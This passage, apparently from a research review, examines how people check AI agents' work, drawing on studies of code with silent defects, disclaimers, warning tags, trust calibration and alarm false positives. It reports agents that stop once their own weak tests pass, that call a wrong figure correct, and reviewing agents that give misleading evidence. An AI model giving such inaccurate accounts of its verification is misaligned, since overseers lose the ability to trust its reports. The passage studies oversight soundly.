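People repaired some defects far more often than others. Nine of 12 people repaired the refund error, but only one of 12 repaired an error in a function that merged overlapping class times. The function also merged back-to-back classes, because it checked whether the next class started at or before the end of the current one when it should have checked only for "before". Average confidence was 4.5 for the refund task and 4.1 for the class times task, so people had little sense of how much harder the second error was to find. The 39% figure therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

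More skilled programmers also repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Why people did better in the second round

Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They repaired 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 (51%) in the last three.

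| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the tests | 33 of 36 | 32 of 35 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Repaired it after a targeted check | 9 | 17 |

Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that people improved because they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better, not because they checked more often. The share of cases with any extra checking hardly changed, but more of the checks addressed the right risk, even though nobody had told people where to look.

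The evidence that participants interpreted results better is stronger than the evidence that they chose better checks. When participants had produced evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. This increase remained statistically significant after adjusting for differences between tasks (p = 0.005), but the increases in task-specific checks (p = 0.170) and in evidence of the defect (p = 0.078) did not reach significance. About half of the overall improvement came from better-chosen checks and about half from recognising and repairing what those checks exposed.

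The first row also records only whether someone made any extra check, so a person who ran one example in the first round and six in the second would count once in each. The table shows that the share of cases with extra checking was no larger, but people may still have made more checks per task.

It is also unclear what caused the improvement. One participant said they had expected to pass all three tasks, failed one, and then suspected "a trap in the questions". But everyone saw their results between rounds and also had more practice by then, so the improvement could have come from the feedback, the practice, or both.

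Seeing the agent fail openly may also have made people briefly more likely to repair silent defects. They repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visibly broken task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers treat this as suggestive, since only six people were in the second group. A failure on one task doesn't show where the defect in the next one is, so if seeing a failure does help, it probably does so by making people more careful in general.

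### A passing test as a verification report

Passing test results serve as a verification report even if the agent writes nothing, because people take them to mean that the work was checked and works. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study ran the tests, saw them pass and "assumed the solution was correct". But according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a passing test suite establishes only that the tested behaviour passed under the tested conditions.

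In each round of the silent-defect study, two of the agent's three first versions were defective, so the chance of a defect before testing was two in three. The visibly broken version failed the tests and the other two passed, so a pass lowered that chance only to one in two. The tests were useful, but they could not distinguish the silently defective version from the correct one. For that comparison, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1, the same as for a blanket caveat.

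A failed test also helps the reader decide where to look more than a passed test does, because it identifies the behaviour that went wrong. A pass gives her some reason to worry less about what the test covered, but no information about the rest. To use a pass well, she has to know what the tests left out, and participants in this study couldn't see the tests. One participant got round this by comparing the requirements with the supplied example. The example didn't test whether the program treated upper- and lower-case tags as the same, so the participant tested that and found the defect.

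A written report could save the reader this work. For the function with the refund error, the agent could write, "I tested approved and cancelled charges but not refunds." Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems should point out untested requirements in this way. The list has to be selective, because every program has endless untested inputs and listing them all would be no more useful than a blanket caveat. An agent that has misunderstood how refunds work may also have no reason to mention them.

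Tests that the agent writes itself are even weaker evidence. They are common because, as Wang and colleagues note, developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to programs in stages, compared the agents' own tests with hidden ones. The agents stopped working when their own tests passed, but passing them barely predicted whether the code would pass the hidden tests. In 95% of cases where an agent built on a stage that had already failed, it never noticed the earlier error.

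Some of these failures concern how the parts of a program fit together. In about 18% of the stages that failed the hidden tests, the tests could not compile, mostly because of mismatches such as a missing function or the wrong type of input. If an agent gives a function the wrong name and then tests it under that name, its test will pass. Writing more tests doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because tests that addressed every listed criterion still missed requirements in the specification.

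Using other agents as reviewers can cause the same difficulty. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which the tests and the reviewing agents sometimes gave incomplete or misleading evidence. The people in charge then had to judge what each reviewer had actually examined.

### Confirmation points during a long task

Instead of delivering one report at the end, an agent can stop along the way and ask the user to confirm its work so far. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that chooses when to stop. If each step has a probability p of being right, the chance that an error has crept in after k steps is 1 − p^k. Leaving aside the rest of the task, the expected time that one confirmation point adds is:

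time to confirm + (1 − p^k) × average time to find the error, correct it and redo the work

Stopping more often adds confirmations, but stopping late makes errors take longer to find and leaves more work to redo. In the paper's image-editing task, each step had a 91% chance of being right, so there was a 68% chance of at least one error in 12 steps. The model calculates which set of stopping points has the lowest total expected time.

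In an experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping baskets, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's confirmation points, they finished in an average of 229 seconds, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The confirmation points cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people (81%) preferred having them.

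The experiment probably overstates the average time saving. The paired trials behind the 13.5% figure all appear to have contained an error, but the model's accuracy figures imply that the agent would finish about a third of its tasks without one. In those tasks, extra confirmations only add time. The study also measured time and preference rather than the share of errors people missed, and the model assumes people recognise an error whenever they check. In a preliminary study with real agents, Zhou and colleagues found that people missed an error in five of 40 trials.

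With confirmation points, people spent 38% less time on each confirmation because they had to consider only the steps since the last one. The model can also allocate checking by placing more stops around steps that are likely to fail, although every step in the experiment had the same chance of error. But with accuracy set at 99% per step in a 16-step task, the model placed a single check at the end. The final report may therefore matter more as agents become more reliable, at least where the only aim is to save time. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory stops for actions with serious consequences, however reliable the agent is.

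### Hedges that neither main study varied

Neither Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues nor Dissanayake and colleagues varied how accurate or specific the agent's own hedges were. The new interface for reviewing web tasks put question marks and crosses beside some requirements, but no participant saw a version that placed these marks more or less accurately. In the coding study, every participant received the same general warning about the tests, which the researchers didn't compare with a warning about a particular requirement.

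The two studies therefore give good reason to doubt that people will find errors just because they have a log, a checklist or a set of passing tests. They don't show how much an accurate flag from the agent would help. Participants could check as much as they liked, whereas the U-Lens experiment allowed only five checks per text, so a better result in either of these two studies could have come from more checking.

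Researchers could use Dissanayake and colleagues' materials for a direct test by giving everyone the same code with the refund error and varying only the agent's message. One group would read that the agent had not tested refunds, another that it had not tested a harmless feature, and a third that the code might contain mistakes. The researchers could then count how many people in each group tried a refund and how many recognised that the total was wrong.

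## Experiments on general disclaimers

A message that the code might contain mistakes is a blanket caveat, and many AI products already show one beneath every answer. Critics complain that people stop noticing these caveats and that the caveats lower people's belief in sound content. These two complaints need separate tests because a caveat can't make a reader doubt the content when she doesn't notice it.

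### Whether people notice a standing disclaimer

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice in three categories: finance, medicine and wellness, and AI-generated information. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a disclaimer at the end in small or bold type, or a banner above the text. People rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each paragraph, how likely it was to be correct and how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. This produced 378 sets of ratings.

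The average influence rating was 3.40 for bold type, 3.26 for the banner, 3.23 for small type and 3.12 for no disclaimer. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence above the middle of the scale, so the question can't have measured influence alone. An effect of the disclaimers could show up only as a difference from 3.12, and placement made no statistically significant difference.

In the AI category, the banner scored 3.11 and no disclaimer scored 3.12, which the study cites as evidence that people skip the text. Each average comes from about 38 ratings and has a margin of error many times larger than the 0.01 difference. A low score also doesn't show that someone missed the banner, since they may have read it and decided that it didn't matter. Nor do the averages show habituation, because that is a change over time and the study doesn't report whether ratings fell between a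 person's first and last paragraphs. During piloting, Todkar had also removed a red border from the banner because it was distracting, which made the banner easier to overlook.

In written comments, some people took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said that it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. If many readers react this way, a blanket caveat could make them check less. But the study doesn't report how many people made such comments, and it doesn't test the idea by comparing trust with and without a disclaimer. It reports average trust by category (4.15 for medicine, 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI), combining paragraphs with and without disclaimers.

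The study also didn't score the paragraphs for accuracy, so it can't show whether an average trust rating of 3.94 was too high. It suggests a hypothesis about honesty but provides almost no evidence about what readers notice. Todkar calls the work exploratory and recommends that future studies track eye movements, reading time and checking.

### A warning that left diagnoses unchanged

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, recorded decisions instead of opinions. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group saw the feedback with the prominent warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

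Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. The trial was too small to establish the title's claim that such warnings fail. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them.

The students also had little need for a warning. They kept their own diagnosis about 85% of the time and gave the AI's advice half as much weight as people in earlier studies gave to advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it. The clinic manager, who has no answers of her own, may accept much more of what the AI tells her.

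The trial can't show whether the warning helped students separate good advice from bad, because the researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous. The results do weakly suggest that students noticed the warning. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059). If that difference is real, the warning led some students to think harder without changing their decision.

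### What other tests of general warnings recorded

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on what people do when an AI system gives them false information, focusing on systems that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. They distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). They conclude that general warnings have the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures reviewed.

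Their table classifies 18 studies by which of the three each one examined. Three studies tested a general warning or disclaimer, and the table lists them under reliance alone. The standard warning tells people to check important information, but these three studies provide no evidence on whether people who see it check more.

One of the three is the trial with medical students. In another, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people a language model's advice on logic questions and on estimating quantities in pictures. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, a standing disclaimer and two other measures each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the advice. This is the pattern to expect from a warning that can't change how items rank against each other. Some participants also became more confident after relying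 on the AI when they shouldn't have.

In the third study, Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source before people read false claims written by an AI. People's general trust in AI fell, but the false claims still influenced them just as much. These readers had evidently taken in the message but didn't apply it to the claim in front of them, so a bigger or brighter warning wouldn't solve the problem.

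The review includes a more promising result from Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who found that descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people detect errors in three different kinds of task. Such descriptions are more specific than a blanket caveat but less specific than a flag. If the clinic agent wrote that it often misreads dates in file names, the manager would have a reason to check the date the text reminders started before checking the rate at Northside. Blanchard and colleagues caution that the evidence for targeted information is still limited.

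The experiments support the claim that general warnings often do little to change which AI answers people accept, which is narrower than the complaint that people stop noticing blanket caveats. People may not have noticed the warnings, but they may also have been sceptical already, or have believed the warning without applying it. None of these experiments followed people through weeks of seeing the same warning, which is how habituation to repeated alarms would develop.

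### General warnings and specific tags on headlines

The best evidence on whether warnings lower belief in accurate content comes from research on false news. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) compared a general warning with tags on individual headlines. In May 2017, they recruited 2,994 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone except a control group rated nine political headlines, six false and three true, from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate").

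Some people first saw a warning about misleading articles, modelled on one Facebook had used, with tips for spotting them. Separately, some saw tags on four of the six false headlines. The tags read either "Disputed" or "Rated false" and named two fact-checking organisations.

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment with tags but no general warning. Its 5,271 participants rated 12 false and 12 true headlines, and some of them saw a "Disputed" tag on half of the false ones. The table gives the change in average rating compared with people who saw neither tags nor a warning, with this experiment's results converted to the same four-point scale.

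| | Tagged false headlines | Untagged false headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning (Clayton and colleagues) | – | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags (Clayton and colleagues) | −0.24 | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |
| "Rated false" tags (Clayton and colleagues) | −0.34 | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| "Disputed" tags (Pennycook and colleagues) | −0.10 | +0.03 | +0.04 |

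The general warning lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 and in false ones by 0.08. The difference is not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the warning reduced belief in true headlines more. But there is also no sign that it helped people tell true headlines from false ones, even though it came with tips for doing so. In signal detection terms, it raised people's threshold for believing a headline and left their sensitivity about the same.

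The tags reduced belief in the false headlines without measurably changing belief in the true ones. People rated 29% of the false headlines as somewhat or very accurate when they saw no tags or warning, compared with 19% with a "Disputed" tag and 16% with a "Rated false" tag.

All of these effects are small, especially those of the general warning. A fall of 0.12 on a four-point scale is about an eighth of the typical spread between ratings, but it matters more when most of the content is sound. If the same changes applied to the clinic analysis, the caveat would lower belief by a total of about 2 points across the 17 sound claims (17 × 0.12) and about 0.2 points across the 3 wrong ones (3 × 0.08), so nearly all the added doubt would fall on sound claims.

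In Clayton and colleagues' study, the general warning lowered belief in true headlines when "Rated false" tags were absent (an estimated effect of −0.12) but not when they were present (+0.02). Perhaps people who could see which headlines were in doubt had less reason to suspect the rest. This is one of several interactions the study tested, so it needs to be replicated, but it suggests that a general disclaimer may do less harm beside good flags than alone.

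### Why untagged items gain belief

The last row of the table shows a drawback of tags. When some false headlines carried a "Disputed" tag, people believed the untagged headlines slightly more, including the false ones. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect. A headline may lack a tag because fact-checkers approved it or because nobody has checked it yet, and a reader who can't tell which should give some weight to the possibility that it was approved. The researchers prove with Bayes's rule that a rational reader would respond this way. Of the participants they asked, 21.5% said untagged headlines had been checked and verified.

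Clayton and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind, but their estimates for untagged false headlines, +0.02 and +0.04, are about the size that Pennycook and colleagues found. Clayton's sample was too small to detect an effect of that size, so the two studies don't conflict.

The effect was larger in a second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, which asked 1,568 social media users whether they would consider sharing each headline. The tag was a red "FALSE" stamped across the picture, on 12 of the 16 false headlines. When there were no stamps, people would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. With stamps, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped false headlines but 36.2% of the unstamped ones. For true headlines, the figure rose from 40.9% without stamps to 44.5% with them.

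Averaged over all 16 false headlines, the stamps still reduced willingness to share from 29.8% to about 21%. But the result depends on flag recall, the fraction of false headlines that carry a stamp. If both effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would have increased sharing of false headlines overall. The true threshold is probably lower, because people who see few stamps have less reason to assume that unstamped headlines have passed a check.

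People were right to trust the unstamped headlines more as a group, so this isn't a simple bias. Half of the headlines were true when none were stamped, compared with 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines when others had stamps. Similarly, an unflagged claim in the clinic analysis has about a 6% chance of being wrong instead of 15%. However, people also give this extra trust to the errors that the flags missed.

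Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. For a third group, they added "TRUE" stamps to 12 of the 16 true headlines, to make it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped ones. The implied truth effect slightly reversed, with the odds of sharing an unstamped headline about 20% lower than when there were no stamps at all. The "FALSE" stamps worked at least as well as before, and people were willing to share 13.7% of the headlines that carried them.

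### From headlines to finished work

The lesson for verification reports is to make the status of every claim clear. If the clinic agent had listed only the four doubtful claims, the manager would have had to guess whether it had checked the other 16. Its statement that it recomputed those 16 serves the same purpose as the "TRUE" stamps. But the experimenters' stamps were always right, so the results show only how much clarity can help when the checks are accurate. An agent can say that a wrong figure is correct, as in the case of the duplicate rows.

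It is less certain that flags on AI output increase belief in unflagged errors. The U-Lens participant who would never have verified an unmarked sentence fits the pattern. But the random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment didn't make people accept more unhedged wrong answers. Those participants had no reason to think anyone had checked the unhedged answers, so the experiment is only a partial test.

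The results on lowered belief apply less directly here, because people in these experiments could only judge headlines, while a reviewer can recheck the work. If a caveat makes the manager doubt a sound figure, she can look it up and find that it is right. That wastes effort, but only the effort of one check. And a small drop in belief changes what she checks only if it pushes a claim past her cut-off.

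However, she has time for only five checks. She can only decide whether to believe the other 15 claims, much as with the headlines. If a caveat makes her doubt all 20, she can't settle 15 of those doubts and may drop sound claims from her presentation. So the harm that Clayton and colleagues found should matter most where the review budget is small compared with the work. Testing this would require measuring false rejection, which none of these experiments did.

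The headlines also had a far higher error rate than most work that people would accept from an agent. Two-thirds were false in one experiment and half in the other. The tags came from independent fact-checkers, whereas an agent flags its own work, and calling a headline false is a much stronger claim than saying that a figure couldn't be confirmed.

### Trust after misleading confidence

The experiments so far show how people respond to a warning when they see it. People who use an agent repeatedly also learn from whether its earlier statements turned out to be right. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar et al., 2023) studied this learning with a betting game.

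Each participant saw 60 questions, one at a time. Each question came with a simulated AI's answer and the AI's confidence as a percentage. The questions were fictional, so nobody could know or look up the answers. The participant judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and immediately saw whether the bet had won.

Ordinarily, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. The researchers call these answers calibrated, but they were not by the usual definition, under which about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. All of them were. The expected calibration error would be about 27 percentage points by the paper's formulas. The scores did separate right answers from wrong ones well. Someone who accepted every answer with a confidence above 45% and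 rejected the rest would judge about 91% of all the answers correctly.

People in the control group, who saw only ordinary answers, eventually judged 92% of them correctly. This is encouraging for flags because it shows that people can learn within minutes to use an informative signal almost perfectly if they see the result each time, even without being told what the numbers mean.

For two other groups, the researchers replaced answers 11 to 15 with misleading ones:

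- **Confidently wrong:** the AI was wrong every time, with a confidence of 70% to 100%.
- **Doubtful but right:** the AI was right every time, with a confidence of 10% to 40%.

Answers 16 to 60 were ordinary again. Bets averaged 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that saw the confident errors. Doubtful right answers reduced bets by much less, but the difference from the control group was still significant. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that confident wrong answers damage trust more than doubtful right ones.

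Five needless doubts reduced people's earnings nearly as much as five confident errors, though they barely reduced people's willingness to bet. After the misleading answers, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, the group that had seen doubtful right answers earned 4.2, and the group that had seen confident errors earned 4.0. The group that had seen doubtful right answers bet more than the group that had seen confident errors but earned about the same, so it must have lost more of its bets. This suggests that the needless doubts made the confidence scores harder to interpret. An evaluator who measured only trust would have missed most of the harm from needless doubts.

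The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. The groups had between 27 and 39 people each.

| Confident errors | Earnings per question afterwards | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

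A single confident error had no clear effect on bets. After five such errors, people were still betting 1.5 cents less than the control group at the end of the game, even though they had seen at least 25 ordinary answers in a row. By then, their judgment had recovered and they judged 90% of the answers correctly, almost as many as the control group, but they were still reluctant to bet on their judgments. If people bet similar amounts whether they were right or wrong, about four-fifths of their remaining loss came from smaller bets and the rest from worse judgments.

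Betting less is like a reviewer continuing to check more than she needs to after an agent has misled her, even when its flags have become reliable again. This lasting increase in checking would barely affect a score for how well she tells right claims from wrong ones. The cause would not be visible in the agent's calibration score either. Expected calibration error was nearly the same in every group because a few misleading answers among 60 hardly change an average.

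Distrust also spread from one topic to another. In a version of the experiment that mixed trivia and mathematics, confident errors in one topic lowered bets by 0.94 cents in that topic and by 0.53 cents in the other. If an agent overclaims about its tests, users might therefore also trust its notes about the data less.

Recovery took many answers, but the whole game lasted under seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect. They didn't test a blanket caveat. The closest comparison is the run of correct answers with low confidence scores, which was worse than a blanket caveat in one respect, because the scores were misleading.

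The biggest difference from everyday work is that the game revealed every error immediately. The manager may not learn for months that the Northside figure was wrong, and until then a confident error doesn't reduce her trust in the agent. She discovers needless doubts much sooner, because if she checks a flagged figure and finds that it was right, she knows straight away that the check was unnecessary. In ordinary use, people may therefore lose patience with an agent that hedges too much well before they lose trust in one that overclaims, even though in the game, confident errors damaged trust more.

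## Evidence from alarms and software warnings with many false positives

The experiments on AI so far were too short to show how people treat warnings that are repeatedly wrong, so we have to look at older fields. Psychologists have studied unreliable alarms in the laboratory for decades, and doctors and security analysts deal with unreliable alerts every working day.

### What false alarms do to later responses

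In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place. They also watched a hard-to-read gauge and pressed a key when its value left the safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials.

One group of students had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm sounded at all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The last group's alarm never sounded when nothing was wrong, but it missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

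| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

Compared with having no alarm, using the alarm that gave false alarms made people detect failures less accurately and take more than twice as long to report them, probably because they double-checked the gauge whenever the alarm sounded. The alarm that missed some failures was not clearly worse than no alarm.

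False alarms also changed what people did when the alarm was silent. For this group, silence always meant there was no problem, so they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But their joystick tracking was worse even before it sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with between 98 and 131 for the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm. They seem to have been watching the gauge anyway. False alarms therefore lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance.

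Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. Their results support this for detecting failures, but the two groups did not differ significantly in tracking, and each had only seven or eight people. The false-alarm group also heard 72 alarms while the other group heard eight, so the interruptions may have caused some of the harm. Flags in a written report don't interrupt the reader, but a manager who has checked several false flags might still rely on the report less and start rereading claims that the agent did not flag.

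Joachim Meyer, who distinguished compliance with alarms from reliance on their silence, argued that compliance should depend on how often alarms are right and reliance on how often silence is right. By this argument, a false flag is a reason to doubt the next flag, but not the unflagged claims. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler later tested whether people keep the two separate. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, list that experiment among several in which false alarms affected both compliance and reliance.

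Manzey and colleagues found no such effect in their first experiment, but they recorded only whether people acted when there was no alarm. The groups in Dixon and colleagues' study also barely differed on that measure, with students accepting 92% of correct silences in the false-alarm group and 93% in the perfect-alarm group. The groups differed in what they watched, which a record of final decisions would not show.

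### Ignoring alarms, and checking them

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or none.

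Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 75% of them makes the right decision 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who responds to every alarm.

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range, with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms being true, depending on the group. Students in a simulated chemical plant placed orders that required mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked the quality of each passing container. In every group, the system flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the percentage of true alarms by changing only how common bad containers were.

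In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, students for whom 10% of alarms were true acted on only about 16% of them, while those for whom 70% or 90% were true acted on nearly all. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. This is the "cry-wolf" effect, but ignoring alarms was also sensible when most were false, because a right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two.

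In the second experiment, 80 new students could open an image that showed for certain whether the container was bad. This took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't place orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one with 90% true alarms. Even people whose alarms were 90% false checked nearly all of them, and they made the right decision on 98%. People whose alarms were 70% true were right on only 82%, because they acted on more alarms without checking.

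The checks took time away from the orders. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, people placed an average of 61 orders per session, compared with 75 in the first experiment. By the checking rule, the group with 10% true alarms seems to have checked slightly too much. Those students heard about 42 alarms per 100 containers, of which about four were true. Catching those four was worth about 17 points, while the 14 lost orders would have been worth 21. This estimate is rough because the 14 is an average over three groups.

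Manzey and colleagues then made each check take about 14 seconds, and still only three of 60 people ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Adding another task did affect the result, and Bliss and Dunn had also found a stronger cry-wolf effect among busier people in earlier research.

A person reviewing an agent's work can usually check a flag, so the later experiments are more comparable. They give some reason to hope that people will tolerate many false flags. But a check in the simulated plant took seconds and always gave the right answer, unlike the clinic manager's checks.

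The experiments also suggest that readers will react to errors in unflagged material. When people could check the containers, they checked significantly more of those that had passed inspection if 93% of the passes were right than if 98% were. The researchers had told them these rates, but the manager would have to find the unflagged errors herself before she could react to them.

### Why a good detector can produce mostly false flags

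In one group, 90% of the plant's alarms were true, while in another only 10% were, although the alarm's ability to detect a bad container was the same for both. Similarly, when an agent makes fewer errors, a smaller share of its flags are true, even if its ability to detect errors hasn't changed.

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its claims wrong, and its flags fall on 90% of the wrong claims and only 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 10 are wrong and 990 are sound:

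flagged errors = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false flags = 0.05 × 990 = 49.5

flag precision = 9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

About 17 of every 20 flags are false because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so flagging even a small share of the correct claims produces many false flags. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Flag precision | Share wrong among unflagged claims | Lift |
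|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 76% | 1.8% | 42 |
| 5% | 49% | 0.55% | 88 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.11% | 145 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% | 168 |

As the agent improves, a smaller share of flagged claims are wrong (lower precision), but the gap in error rate between flagged and unflagged claims grows in relative terms (higher lift). At a 1% error rate, a flagged claim is 145 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, so the flags are an excellent guide to where the errors are. But most of the reader's checks find no error, and she may stop following flags that are still worth following. At 15% precision, a flag justifies a check if missing an error is at least 6.5 times as bad as the effort of checking, assuming that checks always catch errors.

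If the agent's error rate fell from 15% to 1%, it would have to flag only about 0.3% of its sound claims, instead of 5%, to keep precision at 76%. So flags that readers find helpful on today's work may annoy them on a better agent's work, even if the flagging method hasn't got worse.

### Alarms graded by likelihood

A graded alarm, sometimes called a likelihood alarm, uses two or more levels to show how likely it is that something is wrong, rather than being simply on or off.

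Suppose the agent can divide the 59 or so flags from the example with a 1% error rate into strong and weak ones. Ten strong flags mark six wrong claims and four sound ones, and the other 49 mark three wrong claims and 46 sound ones. A reader with time for ten checks finds six errors if she follows the strong flags. If the same flags all look alike, she finds 1.5 on average.

Grading alarms by how likely they are to be true could also limit the cry-wolf effect. The students who stopped responding to an alarm that was right 10% of the time missed every real problem it caught. With two levels, they could have ignored the alarms that were less likely to be true and kept responding to the rest. In a mathematical model of blood-pressure alarms, clinicians who could respond to only some alarms had a better chance of rescuing patients when the alarm also indicated how far the reading had moved. That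 model graded alarms by severity instead of likelihood, and its result is a prediction, not an observation of real clinicians.

Grading flags helps only if the agent can tell which ones are more likely to be right. If its strong flags are right no more often than its weak ones, grading them will only make readers neglect some of the errors.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn that it interacts with another drug the patient takes. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) states that prescribers override most of these alerts, though it describes the alerts as useful. In studies from Asia, Europe and the United States, override rates range from 55% to 98%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, who reviewed 44 studies, note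 that researchers often link poor acceptance to alert fatigue, in which people who see too many alerts stop paying attention to them.

Doctors can have a high override rate without being tired or careless. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alerts concern a real danger to the patient. A doctor who reads every alert and judges each one correctly will override the other 900, a rate of 90%. A doctor who overrides 90% of alerts without reading them will have the same rate, but will override about 90 of the alerts about real dangers.

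To tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones, we need to know which alerts deserved a response. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of decision-support software in healthcare, found that whether an override was appropriate depended largely on the type of alert. A doctor may also override an alert about a drug interaction and still act on it, for example by ordering a blood test to watch for the interaction.

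A system can be worthwhile even if doctors override most of its alerts, because the few they accept may prevent serious harm. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* reports moderately strong evidence that prescription-checking software is associated with fewer medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries from drugs. It also finds moderately strong evidence of benefits from improved or better-targeted software. The case for drug interaction alerts is weaker. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* notes that their relevance and accuracy vary and describes their effect on patients as unproven. It searched for trials and other controlled studies from 1990 through 2024 and included only eight.

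A high override rate doesn't prove habituation either. A doctor who overrides 90% of alerts in her first week and 90% a year later may have been ignoring them from the start, or may have been right to override them throughout. To show that doctors have become less attentive, researchers would need to find that the response rate to alerts that deserve a response falls and stays down.

The same problem would arise if a company counted how often users ignored its agent's flags. If users skip 85% of flags when 85% are false, they may be choosing well. To find out, the company would have to sample the skipped flags and check how many marked real errors.

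### Alerts in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that investigates signs of attack on an organisation's computers. Its base-rate problem is extreme because real attacks are rare compared with the events that can look like them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation in which only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

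Where only one alert in 10,000 is real, an analyst who closed every alert without looking at it would be right 99.99% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how well analysts review alerts, and the same will be true for people reviewing work from a very reliable agent. An evaluator has to look at the rare errors separately.

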